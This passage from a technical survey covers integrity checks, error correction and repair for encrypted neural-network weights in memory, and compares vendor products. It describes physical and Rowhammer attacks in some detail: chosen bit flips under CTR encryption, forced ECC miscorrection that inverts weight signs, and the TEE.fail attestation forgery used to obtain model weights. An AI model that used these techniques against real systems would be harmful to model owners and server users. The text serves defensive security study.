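| Segment MAC, checked after computation | 0.2% | 0.25% |

The extra time closely follows the extra data, so SILK adds less time than the unit-by-unit MACs almost entirely because it reads fewer tags. In the 70-billion-weight model, SILK would read about 550 MB less per token than Dual MAC-256.

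SILK's guard needs 28% more logic area and uses 49% more power than Dual MAC-256's. With ordinary DDR memory, SILK still has a lower energy-delay product (energy multiplied by time) than both Dual MAC designs because it reads fewer tags. With HBM2, which uses much less energy per bit, it only matches Dual MAC-512 at 4 bytes per cycle.

#### When a segment MAC is faster

A segment MAC uses one ordinary tag for each segment. If the chip computes first and checks the tag afterwards, the segment MAC adds 0.25% extra time, compared with 0.41% for SILK. This gives weaker protection because the chip uses weights it has not yet checked.

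A segment MAC can also be faster when it checks the weights before use. In the slowest of ten test cases, it added 3.1% to the time, while SILK added 3.2% at *N* = 2 and 4.6% at *N* = 4, its deepest setting. This comparison assumes that the tags always arrive in time. But SILK needs a buffer of only 2.5 KiB per stream at *N* = 4, compared with 32 KiB for the segment MAC. These buffers match five 512-byte units and two 16 KiB segments, the unit and segment sizes that SILK uses for 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, both buffers should be half as large.

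Speed alone is a weak reason to choose SILK for the 70-billion-weight model, because an ordinary tag per 8 KiB adds the same 0.2% to the traffic and the waits are negligible in matrices this large. SILK's smaller buffers are a stronger reason. At the 600 MHz clock rate used for synthesis, one SILK guard handles 2.4 GB per second, so keeping up with 100 GB per second would take about 42 guards. Their buffers for 4-bit weights would total 53 KiB at *N* = 4, compared with 672 KiB for segment MACs.

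SILK has a clearer advantage when the chip has to check one piece of data before it knows what to read next, such as when a program looks up where it stored parts of the KV cache. SILK can confirm a small lookup table quickly, while a segment MAC has to wait for 8 KiB. In tests that included these lookups, SILK added 0.56% to the time and the segment MAC added 7.19%, even though this segment MAC let other data into the computation before checking it.

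SILK also protects the KV cache and the features with hidden checks. With 8-bit numbers, for example, it uses the spare code −128 as a second way to write zero, so each zero can carry a check bit without changing its value.

SILK is slow for small reads from random places in the weights, because the chip has to start checking at the beginning of a segment. Reading 512 bytes this way took 5.3 times as long as with MAC-256. Language models rarely read weights like this, except when they look up the entry for each input token.

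#### Limits of the evidence

Nobody has reported a physical chip with SILK. The timing results come from simulations of the circuit, and the area and power figures come from synthesis with ASAP7, a 7 nm design kit for research. The accuracy tests cover models of up to 14 billion weights, but the whole-model timing uses one with 0.5 billion. The relative slowdown would probably be no worse for a larger model, because its matrices are larger, so the guard restarts less often for the same amount of data.

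The researchers tested attacks on the confirm gate with checks of only 4 to 8 bits, because successful attacks are common enough to count at those lengths. The results matched their formula. The figures for 36-bit checks come from the formula alone, which assumes that Ascon's scrambling function is ideal.

### Adding encryption

SILK doesn't encrypt the weights, so anyone who can read the memory can copy the model. A designer who also wants secrecy has to decide whether to check the plaintext or the ciphertext.

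In the simplest arrangement, code-then-encrypt, the owner hides the checks in the weights during quantization, then encrypts the weights and the segment tags. On the chip, the data pass through the decryption circuit and then SILK's guard, which sits just before the buffers that feed the multipliers. The owner can later change the encryption key without requantizing the model, because the hidden checks depend only on the weights and SILK's own key.

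This arrangement works with both CTR and XTS. Under CTR, an attacker can flip a chosen bit of a weight but can't calculate the matching check bits, as they could with ordinary parity, because the checks depend on a secret key. Under XTS, the same flip randomises 32 of the 4-bit weights, which the guard also detects. The chip has to decrypt altered data before it can reject them, but the gates keep them out of the computation.

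Encrypt-then-code would let the chip check the ciphertext before decrypting it. This is possible in principle with CTR encryption, because flipping the lowest bit of an encrypted weight flips only the lowest bit of the decrypted weight. The owner could therefore choose the weights' lowest bits so that the ciphertext satisfies the parity equations. But any new encryption key or version number would change the ciphertext, and the owner would have to embed all the checks again.

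Encrypt-then-code can't hide checks in XTS ciphertext, because changing one ciphertext bit to insert a check would randomise a whole block of weights on decryption. A chip that must check XTS ciphertext before decrypting it needs separate tags, such as the 68 MB of segment tags in the 70-billion-weight example.

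## How can altered weights be repaired?

A chip can repair a few flipped bits with an error-correcting code, provided it applies the code to the ciphertext. If there are too many wrong bits for the code to correct, the chip needs another source for the weights, such as parity on other memory chips, a backup copy, or recorded outputs of the network's layers. The chip should always test the repaired weights before computing with them, because a repair can appear to succeed when it has failed.

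### Correction before and after decryption

Error-correcting codes for memory are designed for a few scattered wrong bits, which is how most faults appear in ciphertext. Under XTS, however, decryption turns one flipped bit into about 64 wrong bits, all in the same 128-bit block. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) therefore treats repair after decryption as a separate problem. An inner code confined to one cipher block can't make this repair.

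An inner code can still work if each codeword takes its bits from many cipher blocks. The keyed interleaving in *SANAI* would usually scatter the 16 weights of a garbled block over 16 codewords. Only the top four bits of each weight are protected, so each codeword would contain at most four wrong bits, which even the lighter code can correct. This approach needs one check bit for every three protected bits, compared with one for every eight if SECDED protects the ciphertext.

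### A memory word with an inner and an outer check

Standard DDR4 server memory transfers eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, as *Cerberus* (2026) describes. A 128-bit AES block therefore fills two memory words. Suppose the block holds 16 weights, each with seven bits and an encrypted parity bit, and the memory controller computes SECDED check bits from the ciphertext. The table shows what happens when bits flip in one of the two words.

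| Flipped bits | Outer SECDED code | Decrypted block | Inner parity bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | corrects the flip | the original weights | pass |
| Two | reports an error it can't correct | random, if the chip decrypts it anyway | fail 65,535 times in 65,536 |
| Three | flips a fourth bit in about 56% of cases and reports a repair | random | fail 65,535 times in 65,536 |
| Four | reports no error in about 0.8% of cases | random | fail 65,535 times in 65,536 |

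The 56% follows from how the decoder works. It recomputes the eight check bits and compares them with the stored ones. In the usual SECDED design, an odd number of flipped bits makes an odd number of these comparisons fail. There are 128 such patterns of failure, and the decoder treats 72 of them as single-bit errors, one for each bit in the stored word. Three flips produce one of the 128 patterns more or less at random, so in about 72 of 128 cases the decoder flips a bit that was correct.

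An attacker can also cause miscorrection on purpose. DeepNcode, which stores each weight as a longer codeword, replaces a damaged codeword with the nearest valid one. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) points out that an attacker can flip enough bits that the nearest valid codeword represents a weight of the opposite sign, which the decoder then substitutes for the original. Inner parity under AES would detect nearly all such changes.

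SECDED can't correct the failure of a whole memory chip, which corrupts several bits in every word. Servers that must survive such a failure use stronger codes, known as chipkill, which treat the bits from each chip as a unit. These codes work as well on ciphertext as on any other data.

### Searching for the right correction

The inner check can also help the chip repair errors that the outer code only detects. If two of the 72 stored bits flip, there are 2,556 possible pairs, but the failed comparisons rule out all but about 20. The chip can flip each remaining pair in turn, decrypt the block and test its 16 parity bits. A wrong pair would pass this test in about one of every 3,400 repairs.

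*CSI:Rowhammer*, by Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues, uses a MAC for this search. The design stores a 56-bit tag and eight parity bits in the space normally used for ECC, which together protect 256 bits of data in DDR5 memory or 512 in DDR4. In simulation, the memory controller repaired a single flipped bit in under 20 nanoseconds on average. If more bits are wrong, software tries combinations of bit flips until the tag matches.

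The parity bits shorten the search. Five flips among 256 bits can occur in 8.8 billion ways. Each parity bit covers 32 data bits, so if the five flips are in different groups of 32, the parity bits reduce the possibilities to about 34 million. Juffinger and colleagues report correcting five flips in less than 300 milliseconds and consider correcting up to eight practical.

Each attempt also risks accepting wrong data. With 34 million attempts and a 56-bit tag, the chance of a false match is about one in two billion. Because Rowhammer can damage the tag too, the design also accepts tags with a few wrong bits, which raises the chance of a false match.

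### Synergy

A typical server memory module with ECC has eight chips for data and a ninth for check bits. *SYNERGY* (Saileshwar, Nair et al., 2018) puts a 64-bit MAC in the ninth chip, so the MAC arrives with the 64 bytes it covers. For correction, it stores eight bytes of parity elsewhere in memory, computed by XORing the contents of all nine chips.

A smaller module shows how the repair works. Two data chips hold 1010 and 0110, the tag chip holds 0011, and the parity is 1111. The second chip fails and returns 0000, so the tag doesn't match. The controller first assumes that the first chip is wrong and rebuilds its contents from the parity and the other two chips:

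1111 ⊕ 0000 ⊕ 0011 = 1100

The tag still doesn't match, so it tries the second chip:

1111 ⊕ 1010 ⊕ 0011 = 0110

The tag matches when an attempt restores the original contents. The controller needs at most 16 attempts, even if the parity itself may be wrong. Allowing 16 attempts reduces the strength of the 64-bit tag to 60 bits. The method works with any mode of operation because it repairs the ciphertext.

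Saileshwar and colleagues simulated seven years of operation for a billion devices. With their design, the probability of an uncorrectable error was 185 times lower than with SECDED and five times lower than with conventional chipkill. Programs that use memory heavily ran 20% faster on average than with tags stored separately, although this gain fell to 6% on a system with eight memory channels.

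The parity takes up 12.5% of the memory, and the controller has to update it with every write. Weights don't change during inference, so their parity doesn't need updating then.

The same idea would suit the larger verification units of a language model. For the model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, the owner could XOR each group of 128 units of 8 KiB and store the result as a spare unit, which would take up 273 MB in total. If one unit failed its tag check, the chip could rebuild it from the other 127 and the spare. Reading these at 100 GB per second takes about 10 microseconds. The failed tag identifies the wrong unit, so the chip doesn't need trial and error to find it. The repair would fail if two units in the same group were wrong, which an attacker with write access could easily cause.

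Later designs have combined these functions more closely. Voodoo (Lamster, Schrammel and Mangard, 2024) combines authenticated encryption, DRAM error correction and memory tagging, a technique that helps detect programs' memory-access errors, in a single scheme. Intel (2026) also stores a short MAC in the ECC memory of some servers. Unlike Synergy, Intel's design uses part of the space meant for correction codes, which Intel acknowledges makes the memory less reliable.

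### Reading again, reloading and zeroing

If correction fails, the chip has several other options.

| Response | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the unit again | the error occurred in transit | fails if the stored copy is wrong |
| Reload from a trusted copy | the device has an intact copy | takes longer, and needs storage or a network |
| Set the weights to zero | few weights are affected | loses accuracy |
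| Reconstruct the weights | the device has stored enough related data | needs much storage and computation |

Reading again costs almost nothing, so it makes sense as the first response, although it can't undo a Rowhammer flip.

Reloading is the best general remedy for weights because they are read-only. Juffinger and colleagues reload any memory page that is an unmodified copy of a file, instead of searching for the flipped bits. The device must verify the reloaded copy and encrypt it again for the address where it will be stored. If a memory cell is permanently defective, the device should also move the unit to another address.

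The size of the verification unit determines how much the device has to reload. Santriaji and colleagues store one hash per layer, so they can't tell which weights are wrong and have to restore the whole layer. In the 70-billion-weight model, a layer is 437 MB, which takes about 90 milliseconds to read from a drive that delivers 5 GB per second. Reading a single 8 KiB unit typically takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

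Zeroing altered weights requires no second source for the correct values. RADAR, for example, sets every weight in a group to zero when the group's checksum fails. In the earlier example of a garbled block of sixteen 8-bit weights, the random values changed the chip's sum by about 3,000. Zeroing the block would change it by about 1,300 if the weights have a typical size of 32 steps. Ponader and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing reduced the loss of accuracy, but the loss remained substantial at high error rates.

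Zeroing is risky if an attacker can make the integrity check fail. An attacker who altered one bit in an 8 KiB unit would make the chip zero 16,384 weights of 4 bits each, and could choose the units that matter most.

### MILR

MILR rebuilds the weights of a convolutional network from the arithmetic of its layers. A dense layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, so software that knows enough inputs and the correct outputs can solve for the weights. Suppose a neuron has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The device has recorded that the inputs 1 and 2 give 11, and the inputs 3 and 1 give 18:

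*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 11
3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 18

The only solution is *w*₁ = 5 and *w*₂ = 3, whatever the memory now contains.

Recovering a neuron's weights takes one such equation per weight, so a neuron with a thousand weights needs a thousand. The software can regenerate the test inputs from a random seed, so it has to store only the outputs. A dense layer can still require storing as many outputs as it has weights. A convolutional layer often requires less storage, because it applies the same small filter at many positions in an image and each position gives another equation.

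MILR saves storage by recording correct values only at certain points in the network, called checkpoints. To repair a layer, MILR computes forwards from the checkpoint before that layer and backwards from the checkpoint after it. These calculations pass through the other layers between the two checkpoints, so exact repair requires those layers to be undamaged.

Some convolutional layers provide too few equations to solve for all their weights. For these, MILR stores checksums along the rows and columns of the weight table. A wrong weight causes a mismatch in one row checksum and one column checksum. MILR uses these mismatches to locate the wrong weights and solves only for those.

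#### Tests and storage

Ponader and colleagues tested three small image classifiers with 32-bit weights. One recognises handwritten digits, and the other two sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

| Network | Weights | Backup copy | Data stored by MILR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.67 million | 6.68 MB | 6.81 MB |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.70 million | 2.79 MB | 1.51 MB |
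| CIFAR-10, large | 2.39 million | 9.56 MB | 8.50 MB |

The researchers first flipped individual bits at random. When they flipped one bit in 2,000 in the small CIFAR-10 network, about 11,000 in total, SECDED alone preserved 16.9% of the original accuracy and MILR alone preserved 80.2%. Together they restored the full accuracy, because SECDED corrected most of the single flips and left MILR fewer damaged layers to repair.

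They then imitated decryption errors by flipping all 32 bits of randomly chosen weights, without running an actual cipher. MILR restored the digit network to 99.9% of its original accuracy with up to one weight in 2,000 corrupted. These errors were scattered singly, whereas one flipped bit in XTS ciphertext would garble four neighbouring 32-bit weights.

In tests where an entire layer was replaced with random numbers, MILR recovered every dense layer and every set of biases, but only two of the 16 convolutional layers, because the others had too few equations.

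MILR looks for damage by periodically running test inputs through each layer and comparing some outputs with stored values. On a desktop computer this took 10 to 18 milliseconds, about as long as classifying one image. MILR found every damaged layer in 78.6% of the tests on the digit network and 64.7% on the small CIFAR-10 network. Most of the errors it missed hardly affected accuracy, which is acceptable for memory faults. But because the checks are periodic, the network can use altered weights before MILR finds them. Repair time rises faster than the number of errors, because the systems of equations grow.

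#### MILR compared with a backup

A backup copy would need about as much storage as MILR for two of the three networks, and it could repair any number of damaged layers exactly. Ponader and colleagues object that a backup can't detect errors, but a 16-byte tag for each layer would do that with almost no overhead. MILR's solutions also contain rounding errors, so a repaired floating-point weight may differ slightly from the original and fail the check against the stored tag. With integer weights, the software could avoid this by rounding each solution to the nearest integer.

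Language models consist mostly of dense layers, so protecting one with MILR would probably take about as much storage as keeping a second copy of the weights. In 2023, Santriaji, Solihin and colleagues still described self-healing for encrypted networks as future work. *SANAI* (2026) relies on error-correcting codes instead.

### When alarms deny service

If a chip stops whenever a check fails, an attacker can shut down the model by altering a single bit. A Rowhammer attacker who rents part of a shared server can't switch off the power, so this gives them a new way to do damage.

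In Intel's TDX, a technology that isolates customers' virtual machines, the processor responds to a failed integrity check by returning a fixed pattern in place of the data and marking it as poisoned. *KVM: unmap guest memory using poisoned pages*, a message to Linux developers, explains that reading poisoned data may either raise an exception that software can handle or shut the system down. In *KVM: TDX: Do not clear poisoned pages* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, the developers Dave Hansen and Kai Huang agree that an integrity violation and a hardware error look the same to the kernel.

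A device can limit the damage by responding in stages:

1. It corrects small errors with ECC and doesn't count them as failed checks.
2. If a check fails, it reads the unit again, then reloads it from a trusted copy.
3. If the same address keeps failing, it moves the unit and stops using that part of the memory.
4. It stops or changes its key only after a set number of failures, which has to be lower if its tags are short.

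The first step matters most for large models. Ponader and colleagues use a pessimistic rate of 75,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit of memory, or 21 errors an hour for a 35 GB model. If each error counted once towards SILK's limit of 64 failures, the chip would lock its key after about three hours. Qi and colleagues therefore do not count errors that ECC has corrected.

Repairs can also slow a system down. When a chip has failed, Synergy can need up to 88 MAC computations to repair one read, because the error can also affect the version numbers in its tree. Saileshwar and colleagues suggest recording which chip is faulty, which reduces this to one computation. They also recommend logging corrected errors, since an unusual pattern may reveal an attacker who is causing them. Juffinger and colleagues would let administrators decide how long to search for a correction before restarting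 a program or halting the machine.

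## Which products check the weights they decrypt?

Few manufacturers document a check on decrypted weights. Among the products in the table, only Intel's recent server processors have a documented keyed check on data from external memory, and the check is optional. "Not stated" means that the documents discussed below do not cover the feature.

| Product | External memory | Cipher and mode | Integrity check | Replay detection |
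|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32N6, NPU cipher | flash or RAM | based on Keccak, mode not stated | not stated | not stated |
| STM32N6, memory cipher engine | flash or RAM | AES or Noekeon, block mode or CTR | none under CTR, otherwise not stated | not stated |
| STM32H7S | flash or RAM | AES in block mode or CTR, Noekeon in block mode | not stated | not stated |
| STM32H7B and STM32H73 | flash | AES-128, CTR | not stated | not stated |
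| Microchip's TZAESB circuit | off-chip memory | AES-128, CTR | not stated | not stated |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin and Thor | DRAM | AES-XTS | none by default | none by default |
| Intel Xeon, standard encryption | DRAM | AES-XTS | none against physical attacks | none against physical attacks |
| Intel Xeon (5th generation, and Xeon 6 with performance cores), integrity mode | DRAM | AES-XTS | MAC, length not stated | not stated |
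| AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | DRAM | deterministic, mode not stated | none against physical attacks | none against physical attacks |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | GPU memory | not stated | not stated | not stated |

### The STM32N6

The STM32N6, a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics (ST), has a neural processing unit (NPU) that can read encrypted weights from external flash while it runs a model. Two circuits on the chip can decrypt them, one inside the NPU and one on the path to external memory.

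The NPU's cipher uses Keccak-p[200], a scrambling function from the same family as the SHA-3 hash, according to STMicroelectronics' *Neural-ART accelerator™ (NPU)*. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* lists the cipher's inputs as the data, a 128-bit key, the address, an encryption ID and the number of scrambling rounds. Decryption adds only three or four clock cycles of delay. ST describes no tag or other check on the decrypted data.

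ST does not name the mode of operation but says that encrypting data twice with the same inputs restores the original. XORing the data with a keystream has this property, while applying Keccak-p[200] directly to the data does not. The cipher is therefore probably non-spreading, so an attacker could flip chosen bits of a weight, as under CTR. A developer could check this with ST's encryption tool by encrypting two files that differ in one bit, using the same key and address. If the results also differ in one bit, the cipher uses a keystream.

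STMicroelectronics warns developers not to move encrypted weights, because decryption fails at any address other than the original. The company mentions no alarm if this happens, so the NPU presumably decrypts the moved weights to wrong numbers and computes with them.

Replay would succeed if the owner kept the same key after an update. ST's software fixes the encryption ID at 0 and the number of rounds at 12, so only the key and the address distinguish one version of a model from the next. Changing the key with every update would prevent replay.

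Some of the model's data also remain unencrypted. ST's tools can't encrypt the instructions for the epoch controller, the unit that takes the NPU through the steps of a model. To save time, ST recommends leaving certain configuration parameters unencrypted as well. The main processor can't decrypt weights, so for the layers it runs, the NPU first writes a decrypted copy to working memory. An integrity check has to cover all of these data, because an attacker who can alter the instructions doesn't need to alter the weights.

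#### The memory cipher engine

The second circuit, the memory cipher engine, decrypts data the chip reads from up to four protected regions of memory. It can use AES or Noekeon, another cipher with 128-bit blocks, either in CTR mode or in a mode that scrambles each block separately. STMicroelectronics' *Memory cipher engine (MCE)* states that the engine's CTR mode "offers no protection against bit-flip attacks".

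The table gives the delay in clock cycles for reading 16 bytes. The normal block mode is slower than the fast one because it derives its keys in a way that resists side-channel attacks.

| Cipher | CTR | Fast block mode | Normal block mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Noekeon | 6 | 11 | 21 |

CTR also has an optimisation for sequential reads, which suits neural networks. After an update, software can change a 16-bit version number in the CTR counter, and old ciphertext then decrypts to random weights. However, STMicroelectronics describes no check that would reject those weights.

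In the block modes, flipping one ciphertext bit randomises a block of sixteen 8-bit weights. ST's engine derives its keys from the address, but only once for every two neighbouring blocks. ST's description doesn't make clear whether both blocks use the same derived key. If they do, an attacker could swap them, and both would decrypt to genuine weights in the wrong places.

A developer could put a parity bit in each weight and choose a block mode, so that an altered block would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing all sixteen parity tests. With AES, an isolated read takes three cycles longer in the fast block mode than in CTR. But ST does not describe a parity test in the NPU, so the main processor would have to read and test the weights separately. This would detect lasting faults, but not a change an attacker makes between the processor's read and the NPU's.

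Encrypted parity also depends on a secret key. STMicroelectronics' *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6* (2025) discloses a driver error that made the memory cipher engine encrypt data with a key of zero. The advisory covers only the risk to confidentiality from attackers with physical access, but the same attackers could also encrypt their own weights with correct parity bits. A MAC with a separate secret key would still detect the change. ST has corrected the driver.

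#### Adding a check in software

The STM32N6 has most of the parts a developer would need to build a proper check. STMicroelectronics' *System security* lists a SHA-2 hash circuit, AES circuits that support GCM, and counters that can't be turned back.

At start-up, the chip can authenticate software images that it loads from flash into internal memory. But until the device maker permanently sets a fuse called secure_boot, the chip may run an image even if its signature is wrong. This authentication also doesn't check weights that the NPU later reads directly from flash.

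For a small model, the authenticated software could copy all the weights into internal memory, verify a GCM tag there and let the NPU read only the verified copy. For a larger model, it could copy and verify one verification unit at a time. An attacker can alter the flash but not the copy on the chip, so they could not change the weights between verification and use. To stop replay after a restart, the software could compare the model's release number with one of the irreversible counters. Copying would take time and use internal memory that the NPU also needs for intermediate results, so a developer would have to measure whether the model still ran fast enough.

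### Other microcontrollers

ST sells similar circuits in chips without the STM32N6's NPU. The STM32H7S has three memory cipher engines. One uses AES in block or counter mode, and the other two use Noekeon in block mode only, according to STMicroelectronics' *How to use MCE for encryption/decryption on STM32 MCUs*. The STM32H7B and STM32H73 decrypt external flash with AES-128 in counter mode, according to STMicroelectronics' *How to use OTFDEC for encryption/decryption in trusted environment*.

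Microchip's TrustZone Advanced Encryption Standard Bridge (TZAESB) is a circuit that encrypts and decrypts off-chip memory. It supports only counter (CTR) mode, which Microchip describes as a confidentiality mode.

ST's warning about bit flips applies to any product that uses CTR without a MAC. Parity bits hidden in the weights would therefore not stop an attacker on chips that offer only CTR.

### NVIDIA Jetson

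Jetson modules are small computers with a GPU, for robots, cameras and other devices outside data centres. NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* describes AES-XTS encryption of DRAM on the Orin and Thor generations. The memory controller encrypts data when writing to DRAM and decrypts it when reading it back, so the software doesn't need to change. By default, the encryption covers general-purpose memory as well as specially protected regions. NVIDIA introduced this on Orin in January 2023.

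NVIDIA says the purpose is to protect against hardware snooping and does not mention tags or version numbers. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the DRAM of both generations as encrypted but not integrity-protected by default.

Hidden parity bits would be more useful on a Jetson than on an STM32N6, because developers can program the Jetson's GPU. A program could load sixteen 8-bit weights, test their parity and then multiply using the copy it tested. This test is as strong under XTS as in ST's block modes. An attacker with physical access could still restore old ciphertext after an update, unless the encryption key had changed.

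### How server processors lost replay protection

Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, detected replay with version numbers and a Merkle tree. Later server designs dropped both integrity and replay protection from the memory encryption (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). In exchange, the maximum encrypted memory rose from 512 MB to 1 TB.

For a terabyte of memory, the old design would have needed about 110 GB of version numbers and a tree of about nine levels above them. A model's weights could share a single version number, but a general-purpose memory controller can't distinguish weights from other data.

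Current server processors restrict what other software can do to a customer's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, prevents the hypervisor from remapping a customer's pages. Its access rules apply only to requests inside the processor, so a device wired between the processor and the memory can still change what the memory returns.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Three research projects in 2025 each used an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, and showed that such devices were much cheaper than many people had assumed.

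| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | records ciphertext | encryption that changes with every write |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | redirects addresses | a check on the address and version of the data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | records ciphertext | encryption that changes with every write |

WireTap and TEE.fail read ciphertext without altering memory. They work because AES-XTS is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. If a program handles data with only a few possible values, an attacker can record the ciphertext for each value and recognise it later. A block of weights usually has far too many possible values for this to work, but the cryptographic keys on the same server are vulnerable. Adding a version number to the encryption would prevent the attack, because every write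 would produce new ciphertext.

Battering RAM is a more direct threat to stored weights because it can corrupt them or restore old ones. The same team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but KU Leuven says the new attack is evidence that the underlying hardware remains exposed.

For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, while an earlier estimate for such a setup was about $170,000. They recorded memory traffic on a 5th-generation Intel Xeon and on AMD Zen 5 processors. Zen 5 has a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus.

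The researchers extracted an attestation key from the Intel machine, which had all its security updates. Attestation gives a remote user a signed report of the hardware and software a server is running, and the owner of a secret model typically asks for this report before sending the weights. With the stolen key, a dishonest operator can sign a false report for a machine that has no protection. The owner then sends the weights and any keys needed to use them. Tags on the weights no longer help, because the operator can compute new ones.

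### How the manufacturers replied

Intel replied that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption was meant to provide. It pointed to a 2021 document in which it had already set this limit, and said that AES-XTS provides no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access. It therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. TEE.fail then extended the problem to DDR5 servers, from 4th-generation Xeon to Xeon 6, but Intel kept the same position in its own document, *TEE.fail* (2025).

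Intel recommended one technical measure against Battering RAM, the cryptographic integrity mode of its multi-key memory encryption. In this mode, the processor checks a MAC when it reads data. If the MAC covers the address, it will not match ciphertext that an interposer fetched from the wrong address. Intel does not claim that the mode detects replay, which would also require a protected version number. The mode also can't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because these attacks only read memory and leave every MAC valid.

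Like Intel, AMD treats physical attacks as out of scope. AMD announced no plans to address TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer to a report that attackers with access to the motherboard could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of protected virtual machines (AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

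AMD made an exception for a firmware flaw. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on the security processor that also requires physical access. AMD considered the attack outside its guarantees but released fixes in December 2025 as an extra precaution. Firmware is much easier to change than a circuit. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption engine in its current processors.

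Chuang and colleagues reported in 2026 that some blockchain services were instead starting to check where a server is, either by introducing proof that it is in a trusted data centre or by accepting only processors known to be in secure locations. These measures make a physical attack less likely, but the memory still has no defence against replay. The researchers expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

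### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

A large model usually runs on GPUs, so protecting the server processor's memory covers only part of the weights' path. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode with its own attestation report. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from theirs. With this and a forged Intel report, they ran a chat interface for a language model without hardware protection, while remote users received apparently valid evidence that the protection was on.

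Even a genuine attestation report describes only the GPU's state when the report was signed. Like a signature check at load time, it can't reveal later changes to the weights in GPU memory.
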